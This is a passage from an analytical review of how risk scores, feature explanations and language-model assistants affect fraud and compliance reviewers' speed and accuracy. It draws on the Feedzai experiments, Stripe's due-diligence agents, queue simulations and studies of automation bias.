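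The score made analysts 15 seconds faster per payment but lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and analysts with the score did almost no better. They declined one fraudulent payment in four and nearly one honest payment in five.

Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but never all of it. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the three explanation methods differed significantly in accuracy from the score alone. Even the drop from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 10% instead of the usual 5%.

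Jesus and colleagues also had all three analysts judge some of the same payments. Any two analysts agreed 76.7% of the time with data only, 63.3% with the score and 84.6% with LIME. The drop with the score is very weak evidence that scores make analysts less consistent, because the first two percentages would fit a shared set of just 20 payments (46 and 38 agreements out of 60 pairwise comparisons).

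The comparison of the explanations themselves is more reliable. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their features, or between one and two of the six. LIME also named the same feature in about 90% of its explanations. An analyst's understanding of why the model flagged a payment would therefore depend heavily on which method the firm had chosen.

### The second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the first experiment was too unlike real work, so they ran a new one with the same merchant. Their later conference paper confirms that the three analysts were also the same. They reviewed only payments they hadn't seen before. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the merchant's actual review band. The analysts could escalate a payment as well as approve or decline it, and they reviewed 500 payments in each condition instead of 200 or 300.

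The researchers also added two kinds of placebo explanation. One showed features picked at random from the model's inputs. The other showed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase, the house number, or whether the amount contained a 4, each coloured red or green at random. If real explanations help because of their content, analysts should do better with them than with placebos.

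### Measuring mistakes in money

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, so Amarasinghe and colleagues designed a measure called percent dollar regret. It is the revenue the merchant loses through wrong decisions, as a share of what it would earn if every decision were right:

regret = (3 × missed fraud + 0.8 × honest payments declined) / (4 × all honest payments)

Each term is a total in dollars. The 3 and the 0.8 are the merchant's costs for the two kinds of mistake. The 4 is what an honest payment is worth, which is the sale itself plus an estimated three times as much in later business from the same customer. (The paper gives the weight for missed fraud as −3, because it is a loss. In the formula for regret it has to be positive, or each missed fraud would count as a gain.)

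Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The analyst misses 7 of the frauds and wrongly declines 10 legitimate payments.

- Missed fraud costs 7 × $300 = $2,100.
- Wrongly declined payments cost 10 × $80 = $800.
- Perfect decisions would have been worth 85 × $400 = $34,000.

The regret is $2,900 / $34,000, or about 8.5%. The analyst's accuracy is 83%, slightly worse than the 85% from approving everything. But approving everything would miss all 15 frauds and cost $4,500, a regret of 13.2%. The analyst therefore saves the merchant $1,600 compared with approving everything, despite the lower accuracy.

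### What the score changed

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Honest payments declined | Escalated | Mean time | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
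| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

This time the score raised accuracy by almost six points, and the analysts escalated fewer than half as many payments. They also said they were sure of 24% of their decisions, instead of 12%.

Regret hardly changed, because the score didn't help analysts catch more fraud. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from declining fewer honest payments, a mistake that costs the merchant less than missing fraud. A merchant would have to avoid almost four wrongly declined payments to make up for one missed fraud of the same value. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the same signals as the analysts, so the score helps them reach the same conclusion sooner without adding new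 information.

The fall in regret from 9.5% to 8.9% wasn't statistically significant, even when the researchers tried other plausible costs. If the fall were real, it would save about $200 per 100 payments in the example above (0.6% of $34,000), which could matter to a large merchant. The experiment was too small to show whether it was real.

Most of the time saving comes from fewer escalations. The mean times include ten minutes for every escalated payment, to allow for the senior analyst's work. With data only, analysts escalated 5.9% of payments, which accounts for about 35 of the 79 seconds. With the score, escalations account for 13 of the 51 seconds.

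| | Data only | Data and score | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's own time | 43.8 s | 38.1 s | 5.7 s |
| Allowance for escalation | 35.4 s | 13.2 s | 22.2 s |
| Mean time | 79.2 s | 51.3 s | 27.9 s |

About 80% of the time saved therefore comes from sending fewer payments to a senior colleague. The analysts' own work became only about 13% faster. A firm whose senior analysts spend three minutes on each escalated payment would save much less than 28 seconds, and a firm with no escalation would save about six seconds.

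### Explanations and placebos

Explanations made the analysts slower. Compared with the score alone, SHAP added 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter added 14, both statistically significant increases. LIME added six seconds, which was not statistically significant. None of the three significantly changed accuracy, regret or the escalation rate.

The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant facts, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% with the real ones. LIME had both the highest accuracy in the experiment and the highest regret, presumably because the frauds that analysts missed with it happened to be large.

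The real explanations did make the analysts more confident. They were sure of their decisions 27% of the time with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, up from 24% with the score alone. They also rated the information they were given more highly. With the placebos, their confidence fell back to roughly the level of the score alone, and they rated the information lower than when they had seen only the payment data, even though all of that data was still on the screen.

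The analysts in Feedzai's experiment could tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but their decisions didn't change even when their ratings of the explanations went up. This is a problem for evaluations that ask reviewers whether they like an assistant, which is how several of the newer systems have been tested. OCBC's analysts liked their written rationales, and six investigators rated draft reports from Naik and colleagues' system at 70% for completeness and 61% for time saved. Those ratings may well be right, but they don't show whether the systems improved decisions.

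The results do not rule out an effect from explanations. Analysts who saw only the score declined 49.3% of frauds, and the share was lower in all five conditions that added something to the score. With irrelevant facts, it was 29.9%. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so analysts caught roughly 22 with irrelevant facts and 37 with the score alone. A gap that large would be unusual by chance alone, though less so when it is picked from five comparisons. The drop of about ten points with real explanations could easily be chance. But with so few frauds, the experiment would probably have missed any real change in recall of less than about 20 points, including a harmful one.

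The analysts may have been slower because they were checking the explanations. In interviews afterwards, one said they had carefully read the explanations and compared them with the data, and expected to get faster as they came to trust them. Another had stopped using explanations that didn't make sense. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that some of this checking might not happen in a normal working day. If so, the experiment overstates how much explanations slow analysts down, and it may also understate the risk that a busy reviewer will accept a bad explanation.

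The researchers also suspected that the analysts learned to ignore explanations over time, since they were faster with random features, which came near the end, than with SHAP, which came first. A simpler reason for the difference is that the analysts escalated fewer payments with random features, so the escalation allowance added less time. Without the allowance, they spent about 48 seconds per payment with SHAP and 49 with random features, so they hadn't become quicker at reading.

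### Why the two experiments disagree

The most obvious difference between the experiments is the fraud rate, and it is possible to work out how much of the disagreement that explains. The first experiment reported how often analysts declined frauds and how often they declined honest payments. If those two rates stayed the same in a queue with 15% fraud, accuracy would be

0.15 × share of frauds declined + 0.85 × share of honest payments approved

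| What the analysts saw | First experiment, 50% fraud | First experiment, recalculated for 15% fraud | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

After this adjustment, the experiments agree fairly well in every condition except the one where analysts had the score alone, which shows a gap of ten points. The gap is less than half a point with data only and no more than three points with explanations.

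The adjustment also reverses one of the first experiment's main conclusions. Jesus and colleagues found that analysts were most accurate with data only. At the merchant's real fraud rate, analysts behaving the same way would have been more accurate with any of the three explanations than with data only, because they declined fewer honest payments when they saw an explanation.

It is harder to explain why the analysts did worse with the score alone than without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts did badly because they were used to a queue with little fraud, while half of this sample was fraud. The analysts did approve most payments in the first experiment, which fits this explanation, but they had the same habits in every condition, so it doesn't account for the difference the score made.

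The scores may have misled the analysts. Because the sample deliberately included extra frauds, a payment with a score that normally means a 15% chance of fraud would have had about a 50% chance in this sample. An analyst who trusted the score would therefore have approved too many frauds. This could explain why the share of frauds declined fell from 36% to 25%, but not why analysts declined more honest payments.

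In the first experiment, accuracy dropped when the score appeared and then seemed to recover when explanations were added. Chance probably explains much of this pattern, because the score-only condition had only 200 payments and an unlucky batch would produce the same result. The second experiment had more payments and a realistic fraud rate, so its finding that the score helps deserves more weight. The first experiment is still a useful warning to anyone who tests an assistant on a sample with extra fraud and shows reviewers a score designed for ordinary traffic.

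### Three analysts and a fixed order

Both experiments used the same three analysts. They were the only ones available for this merchant, but three people can't represent a profession. One of them was much faster than the other two. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a regression to control for the analyst and the value of the payment, and the score still saved 28 seconds, so the result doesn't come from one unusually quick person. But the experiments can't show how other analysts would react to a score, or whether a beginner would gain more from explanations than an expert.

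Because there were so few analysts, the researchers randomly assigned payments, rather than analysts, to conditions. Every analyst worked first with data only, then with the score, and then with explanations, so some of the score's apparent benefit could be due to practice. Practice can't explain why the analysts slowed down when explanations were added, so that finding is more reliable than the one about the score.

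The order also matters for the analysts' confidence, which tended to rise during the experiment but fell for the placebos, which came last. So the analysts weren't simply getting more comfortable.

During the experiment, the analysts received no feedback on which decisions they had got wrong. They said this was an important difference from their normal work, where they received feedback regularly. With feedback, they might have learned which explanations to trust. They also asked for information on how accurate similar explanations had been in the past, which neither experiment offered.

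### Has anyone repeated this with language models?

No published experiment appears to have given payment analysts the same kind of cases with and without a language model's rationale and measured their decisions. Gabani looked for such evidence in a July 2026 survey, which covers papers found up to May. Of its 18 sources on fraud and investigation, only three had any evidence from people or users. None reported a clear time per decision, a cost per decision or a test of calibration.

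At most three studies are relevant, and none shows how a written rationale affects a payment analyst's decisions. Shuster and colleagues tested their investigation agent without involving analysts. Ding and Zhou's study includes a comparison with reviewers, but it covers telecom fraud, not payments. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) is a controlled experiment with 750 people, but it tested warnings about phishing messages on ordinary users.

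The survey also has limitations. Gabani sorted the papers alone, and notes that little has been published about fraud at traditional banks, partly because firms don't want to help criminals. Some payment companies have very likely run such tests and kept the results private. JD.com's randomised test had no group of reviewers who worked with the score alone.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026) reports the nearest later experiment. Its 37 participants, including professional analysts, worked in a realistic fraud-detection system and produced 3,735 decisions or other interactions across five datasets. The larger sample answers the complaint about three analysts. The experiment tested Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, and found that standard technical measures of explanation quality didn't match how well people decided. The researchers warn that firms may be choosing explanations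 that encourage automation bias without improving decisions. The explanations were again feature attributions, with no language model involved.

In an older study, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) gave alerts to 159 people who knew the basics of explainable machine learning. SHAP made no significant difference to how well they processed the alerts, and the model's confidence score remained one of their main sources of evidence. This supports the finding, from three analysts at one merchant, that feature lists don't improve decisions.

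It is uncertain whether this also applies to written rationales. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested language-model explanations of forecasts, built on feature attributions, and found that well-written explanations weren't necessarily useful. However, the study used other language models in place of human readers, and the researchers say that tests with people are still needed. A result from outside fraud is more hopeful. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an assistant made people reviewing court cases faster and more accurate.

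The Feedzai results give some reason to expect a rationale's content to matter more than its wording. If a score and its main features mostly repeat what an experienced analyst can already see, turning those features into a paragraph is unlikely to help much. It could easily make the analyst more confident, though, because a fluent paragraph can look like a real explanation. A rationale that adds new information, such as a customer's contradictory answers or a similar past case, is more likely to change a decision for the right reason.

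A platform could test this by repeating the second experiment with four conditions: the score alone, a feature list, a language model's rationale, and a placebo rationale based on true but randomly chosen facts. The test would need many more payments than the original experiment. Each condition would need about 390 frauds to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in frauds caught from 50% to 60%. At a 15% fraud rate, that means about 2,600 payments per condition. At 38 seconds per payment, each condition would take about 27 hours of work, so a team of ten could complete all four in about 11 hours each. Slower reading would add a few hours.

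## How much faster does review become?

Time is much easier to measure than accuracy. Software records when a reviewer opens and closes each case, but it can take months to find out whether the decision was right. This is probably why payment companies that give their reviewers language models mostly publish time savings.

The most detailed account comes from Stripe, where agents cut the median time per review by 26%. But these are compliance reviews of businesses, not fraud decisions about card payments, and Stripe has published no figures on its reviewers' accuracy with or without the agents.

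### Stripe's compliance agents

*Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* (Phillippi and Cui, 2026) describes how Stripe built the system. Phillippi and Cui work at Stripe and wrote the article with staff of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells Stripe access to the models, so it is partly an advertisement. According to ZenML's *AI-Powered Compliance Investigation Agents for Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025), a summary of a talk by the same team, the reviews are enhanced due diligence, a closer investigation that financial-crime rules require. A reviewer might go from a simple company in California to working out who owns a group of companies in Singapore, under different rules. Analysts had been spending up to 80% of their time collecting documents from separate systems.

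A review now works like this:

1. Stripe splits the review into small questions and arranges them by dependency, so that each question comes after the ones it relies on.
2. Before the reviewer opens the case, an agent researches the questions that don't need an earlier answer.
3. For each question, the agent's language model decides what it needs to know and requests a tool, such as a database search. The software pauses the model, runs the tool and gives the model the real result. The model then requests another tool or writes an answer.
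4. The reviewer reads the agent's findings and answers the question.
5. The software can pass the reviewer's answer to an agent as background for later questions.
6. The reviewer makes the final decision, and Stripe keeps a log of every step the agent took.

Pausing the model in step 3 prevents it from making up a search result, although it can still misread a real one. Stripe's engineers split the review into small questions because they thought an agent given a whole review would spend too long on the wrong things. The small questions also make testing easier. People check an agent's answers to a question against the standard for human reviewers before Stripe uses those answers in live reviews.

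A mistake in one answer can spread to later questions. Suppose one question asks who owns a business and the next asks whether any owner is under sanctions. If the reviewer accepts a wrong name, the agent will check the wrong person for sanctions, and a clean result will look reassuring. So far this risk is limited, because the 26% time saving comes mainly from questions that agents can research before the review starts. The risk will grow as Stripe extends the agents to later questions, which the company expects to save more time.

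Reviewers rated the agents' work as helpful over 96% of the time. The team considers a high rating essential because reviewers who often find an agent unhelpful will go back to doing the research themselves. If each review had ten questions and unhelpful answers were spread at random, a 96% rating would still mean that about a third of reviews had at least one unhelpful answer. Reviewers will also probably rate an answer as helpful if they haven't noticed a mistake in it.

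If a reviewer did spend 80% of a review collecting documents, and the whole 26% saving came from that work, the agents removed only about a third of that time. Phillippi and Cui don't give the time in minutes or the number of reviews, and they describe no comparison group. The article's only detection figure is for a different problem, card testing, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers. It says 95% of these attacks are identified in real time.

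### What other companies have measured

Other companies report larger savings, but they measured different things. Grab, a delivery and payments company in Southeast Asia, uses an agent to investigate accounts that criminals may have taken over. *Meet Bumblebee* (Ankur, 2025) describes how the Indian payment company Razorpay checks merchants' websites for signs of fraud. Webull quotes a May 2026 post by Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, about restrictions on customers' accounts. *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening* (AWS, 2025) covers checks against sanctions lists.

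| Company and task | Reported result | What it measures | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, due diligence | 26% less | Median handling time | Over 96% helpful ratings |
| Grab, account takeovers | 22 minutes to 3 | Handling time per ticket | "Zero-error rate", no method given |
| Grab, fraud investigations | 45% less | Average handling time | No separate figure |
| Razorpay, merchant websites | 75% less | Time per review, previously about 4 minutes | "Higher accuracy", no figures |
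| Coinbase, account restrictions | 90% faster | Time to resolve a restriction | People check every outcome |
| Amazon, sanctions screening | 60% of cases automated | Share of cases | 96% accuracy, 96% precision, 100% recall |

Grab's 3-minute figure may not mean that its investigators work faster. Grab also reports automating 87% of these cases. If those took no human time and the other 13% still took 22 minutes each, the average would be 2.9 minutes. An earlier Grab article gave the original time as 23 minutes, which would make the average 3.0. The match could be a coincidence, but automating those cases could account for the whole reported saving.

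Razorpay's reviewers were checking 10,000 to 12,000 websites a month, so a 75% cut in review time would free roughly 500 to 600 hours a month. Ankur also reports that the system's success rate rose from 88% to over 99%, but this is the share of cases that ran to the end without a technical failure, so it includes any completed run that approved a fraudulent merchant.

Grab also reports over 99.8% accuracy for its agents in general, but Amazon is the only company in the table that gives precision and recall as well. If Amazon's recall was 100%, every error was a false positive. Those errors made up 4% of all cases and also 4% of the cases marked positive, so the agents must have marked nearly every case positive, even allowing for rounding. This is strange, but perhaps the test cases were mostly genuine matches, or perhaps "positive" meant that the agents could clear the case, which would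 make the errors sanctioned parties that the agents let through.

### From time saved to extra capacity

If the time per case falls by a fraction s, the same team can complete 1/(1 − s) times as many cases. A 26% reduction allows 35% more cases, since 1/0.74 is about 1.35. A 45% reduction allows 82% more, and a 75% reduction allows four times as many.

This calculation needs the mean time per case, because a team's total work depends on the mean. Stripe reports the median, which can fall by a much larger percentage. Suppose five reviews take 20, 30, 40, 60 and 250 minutes, and an agent saves 10.4 minutes on each. The median falls 26%, from 40 minutes to 29.6, but the mean falls only 13%, from 80 to 69.6. The team can then complete 15% more reviews, not the 35% calculated from the median. If the agent instead saves 26% of the time on every review, the median and the mean both fall 26%. ZenML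 calls Stripe's 26% an average, so it isn't certain which of these cases is closer to the truth.

The mix of cases also has to stay the same, but it changes when software settles the easy ones, as Monzo's does. OCBC's new classifier for money mules raised the number of alerts by 43%, which would more than use up a 35% gain in capacity.

### Why a small saving can shorten the queue so much

Customers care about how long they wait for a decision, and most of that time may pass before anyone opens the case. In a simple model with one reviewer, the mean wait is

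wait = time per case × b / (1 − b)

where b is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. At 90% busy, the wait is nine times as long as the case itself takes. At 67% it is only twice as long.

Suppose 9 cases arrive each hour and each takes 6 minutes on average. An assistant cuts that average by 26%, to 4.44 minutes. Later, the number of cases grows until the reviewer is as busy as before.

| | Cases per hour | Time per case | Reviewer busy | Mean wait | Not decided within 30 minutes |
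|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 9 | 6 min | 90% | 54 min | 61% |
| With the assistant | 9 | 4.44 min | 67% | 9 min | 10% |
| After volume grows by 35% | 12.2 | 4.44 min | 90% | 40 min | 51% |

In the model, cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, handling times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and the reviewer is always on duty and takes cases in order. No case leaves the queue before the reviewer handles it. Less variable handling times would shorten all three waits, and a team sharing one queue would have shorter waits than a single reviewer who was equally busy. Waits could be longer in real queues that build up every afternoon.

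With the assistant, the average time from arrival to decision falls by 78%, from 60 minutes to about 13, although the reviewer works only 26% faster on each case. Coinbase's 90% figure also measures the time to resolve a case, so it can't be compared with Stripe's 26%. If the queue was long, a fairly modest saving in staff time could have produced the 90% reduction.

The third row shows what happens if the firm uses all the time saved to review more cases. Cutting staff has a similar effect. Coinbase planned to cut about 14% of its workforce as part of a move to smaller teams, according to crypto.news, which gives no figure for reviewers.

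### When waiting means that the payment goes through

A long queue can determine the outcome of an instant payment, whereas it is mostly an inconvenience in a due-diligence review. The Philadelphia Fed argues that faster payment systems have left fraud teams less time to verify requests, so firms now need to reduce delays in their own systems as well as improve accuracy.

On Brazil's Pix, for example, a held transfer goes through after 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and the money is then hard to get back. In 2025, the central bank's recovery scheme returned about 9% of the money in accepted claims. In one case that Zeimarani and colleagues describe, the criminals moved the money out of their first accounts within two to four minutes of receiving it.

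To study the queue, Zeimarani and colleagues built PixSim, a simulator with about a million accounts, set up to match public statistics on Pix. A predictive model scores each transfer. Under a fixed rule, the bank blocks those with the very highest scores and holds others above a lower threshold for an analyst. The held transfers make enough work for about five analysts. This is what happened with different team sizes, averaged over ten simulations:

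| Analysts | Held transfers that expired without a decision | Victims' money lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% |

With no checks, victims lost 78%. A different rule, which holds fewer transfers as the queue grows, let only 12% expire with three analysts. Victims lost about as much money as they did under the fixed rule with the same team size, because fewer transfers were held for checking.

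These results give a rough idea of what an assistant might do. If it cut the time each check takes by 26%, four analysts could do about as much as 5.4 analysts without it. The share of held transfers that expired might then fall from 59% to somewhere between 2% and 19%.

Better scheduling might help as much as an assistant. With six analysts' worth of hours spread evenly through the day, 52% of held transfers expired. When Zeimarani and colleagues moved the same hours to the times when most transfers arrived, only 2% expired. A bank could try this before buying an assistant.

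The main weakness of these results is that the researchers had no data on how analysts work. They assumed that a check takes a median of 6 minutes and that analysts stop 55% of the scams and 85% of the account takeovers they review, however busy they are. They also assumed that every bank uses the same rule, and their simulated criminal accounts are easier to spot than real ones. The estimates of money lost are therefore less reliable than the general finding that expiry rises steeply once a team falls behind.

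Under the assumed figures, a faster but less careful check can stop more scams when many held transfers expire before review. With four analysts and no assistant, the team reviews 41% of held scams and stops 55% of those, or about 23% of the total. If an assistant reduced expiry to 19%, the team would review 81% and stop more scams than before as long as analysts recognised more than 28% of those they reviewed, down from 55%. With six analysts, only 2% of held transfers expire, so almost any loss of accuracy would let more scams through.

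### Costs that handling time leaves out

Handling time doesn't include the cost of running the model. An agent rereads its whole conversation each time it gets a new result. If ten steps each add the same amount of text, the model reads 55 portions of text (1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 10) rather than ten. Stripe cut its costs by 60% with prompt caching, which lowers the price of text that the model has already processed, but it hasn't published the remaining cost per review.

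Rework can also cancel much of the time saved. Suppose the average review falls from 40 minutes to 29.6, but the share of cases that someone has to reopen after an appeal or a mistake rises from 5% to 15%. If a reopened case takes another 90 minutes, the average total falls only from 44.5 minutes to 43.1. The saving is then 3%, compared with a reported 26% that leaves out rework.

In payment fraud, missed fraud is usually the largest cost that a measure of review speed leaves out. At the merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, analysts with a risk score spent about 38 seconds of their own time on a payment. Saving 26% of that is 10 seconds, worth about 8 cents if an analyst costs $30 an hour. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs this merchant $300, as much as the faster review would save on about 3,600 payments. About 545 of those payments would be fraudulent, so missing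 one more $100 fraud in every 545 frauds would cancel the saving.

Tan and colleagues paid 1.8 cents for a single rating. At that price, five calls to the model would cost more than the 10 seconds were worth, so an assistant for short payment reviews has to improve decisions or shorten the queue to be worth having. The saving is much larger in long compliance reviews, where 26% of an hour is worth nearly $8 at the same wage.

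### Useful speed and skipped checks

Reviewers can also save time by checking less. Suppose a review takes 40 minutes, with 24 spent collecting documents and 16 spent reading and judging them. An agent that cuts collecting by 10.4 minutes shortens the review by 26% and leaves the full 16 minutes for reading and judging. A reviewer who does all the collecting but cuts reading and judging to 5.6 minutes saves the same amount of time.

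A firm can start by timing these stages separately. It can also check whether difficult cases still take longer than easy ones. This is a better sign of careful review than the number of records reviewers open, because an agent that puts the right record on the screen makes some searches unnecessary. If reviewers start to spend the same few minutes on every case, or decide faster than anyone could read the agent's findings, they are probably accepting its answers without checking them. A drop in escalations needs the same scrutiny. It accounted for about 80% of the time that a risk score saved the merchant's analysts, and analysts may escalate less because cases are clearer or because the score makes them seem clearer.

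An expert may need only seconds to see that a case is simple, so timing alone can't answer the question. The firm also has to assign cases at random to reviewers with and without the agent, then have colleagues decide a sample again without seeing the agent's findings or the first decision. The firm would need about 3,800 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%.

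The test would be more informative with a third group of reviewers who worked without the agent but had 26% less time. If they did as well as the group with the agent, the firm could have had the same speed and accuracy by setting a shorter time limit.

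## Do reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

A reviewer gets the most out of an assistant by accepting its verdicts when they are right and overruling them when they are wrong. Two rates describe how well someone does this. The follow rate is how often the reviewer accepts a correct verdict, and the recovery rate is how often the reviewer reaches the right decision when the verdict is wrong. If a is the assistant's own accuracy, then

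team accuracy = a × follow rate + (1 − a) × recovery rate

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both rates with 80 university students. Each student answered ten difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with a suggested answer from ChatGPT-5. The researchers picked questions so that six of the suggestions were right and four were wrong, which makes a 60%. Students who also read the model's explanations followed 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones:

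0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475 = 0.725

These students were right 72.5% of the time, well above the model's 60%. But suppose the same rates applied to an assistant that is right 93% of the time, which is about what Google reported for its own:

0.93 × 0.892 + 0.07 × 0.475 = 0.863

In 1,000 cases, the reviewer would correct 33 of the assistant's wrong verdicts but reject 100 right ones. Together they would be right 86% of the time, which is less often than the assistant alone.

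For the reviewer to add accuracy, the corrections have to outnumber the right verdicts that the reviewer rejects:

(1 − a) × recovery rate > a × (1 − follow rate)

or, rearranged,

a < recovery rate / (recovery rate + 1 − follow rate)

At the students' rates, review improves on the assistant's accuracy only if the assistant is less than 81% accurate. If the assistant is 93% accurate, even a reviewer who corrected all its mistakes would reach only 90% if they accepted its correct verdicts as often as the students did. To match the assistant's 93% while correcting 47.5% of its mistakes, a reviewer would have to accept 96.4% of its correct verdicts.

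The students' rates may not apply to fraud review. A student who rejects a wrong LSAT answer can still pick another wrong one, whereas a reviewer who rejects a wrong "not scam" verdict has only the correct verdict left. People also probably overrule a reliable assistant less often than one that is wrong four times in ten, which would raise the follow rate and lower the recovery rate.

### When explanations help people spot errors

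Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of support on the LSAT questions. They also ran a similar experiment with 100 students on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. The model was again right 60% of the time.

| Task and support | Right answers followed | Wrong answers recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
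| LSAT, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, with the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, with the model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |

The LSAT results are good evidence that explanations do more than persuade. Students who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and also caught more of its wrong ones than students who saw only its answers. However, the figures for caught errors come from only 80 decisions in each group, with 38 errors caught with explanations and 22 without.

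On the puzzles, students with written explanations recovered from about one in six wrong answers. The differences in recovery between the puzzle groups fell just short of statistical significance, and the probabilities came from a different model, so the explanations may not have caused these differences.

The contrast may arise because some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Students could compare an LSAT explanation with the text of the question, but a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to follow. Fraud rationales contain some statements that are easy to check and others that are not. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that the receiving account is nine days old, but has no quick way to check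 that a customer's story "is consistent with a genuine purchase".

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who mostly couldn't check a language model's answers. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems along with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

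| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

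Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because the full reasoning produced the same difference between right and wrong answers and the same overall accuracy of 60.4%. Every kind of explanation did better than no explanation.

People accepted about half of the wrong answers, whatever they were shown. They accepted the most when the explanation gave reasons only for the answer, as many fraud rationales do, and the fewest when it gave reasons for and against it, as Google's assistant does. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 11-point gap between those two groups could easily be chance.

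When participants found the model's full reasoning helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct, but they were right in only 55.8% of those judgements. Companies such as Stripe report how helpful reviewers find an assistant, but a high rating may not mean that reviewers catch its mistakes.

### Research that confirms the first answer

A fraud reviewer can usually look things up, which should make a model's wrong verdicts easier to catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this in two studies, using questions with two possible answers on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75%.

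In the first study, 192 people questioned the model before answering. They were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but the improvement in overall accuracy wasn't significant.

The task in the second study was more like an investigation. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, with a written answer from GPT-4, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got GPT-4's list of things to look up. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it.

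After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, so someone checking them one by one will find plenty of support. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a fraud rationale by confirming the customer's age, the device and the delivery address without asking whether they explain the payment.

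Another ten people did the research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them, with 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random. Still, the scores suggest that people who had the model's answers mostly copied them. If an assistant has this effect on a fraud team, the weakest reviewers will become more accurate and the best ones less accurate, and the team's average accuracy may not change.

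Both studies used old models, but this matters less than usual because the researchers chose questions so that the model was right on 75% of them. A current model might still make mistakes that are harder to spot.

### Professionals doing their own work

Few of these participants were experts in what they were judging, which may exaggerate the problem. Ziadeh and Knoche's *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept automated outputs without enough checking, and four that found little or none. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. Two others gave experts a task that wasn't part of their job. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and they include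 all four that found little or none.

This is a reasonable argument for expecting fraud analysts to do better than students. It rests on a simple count, however, which takes no account of the size of the studies or of the effects. (The groups that Ziadeh and Knoche describe also add up to ten studies with bias, not nine.)

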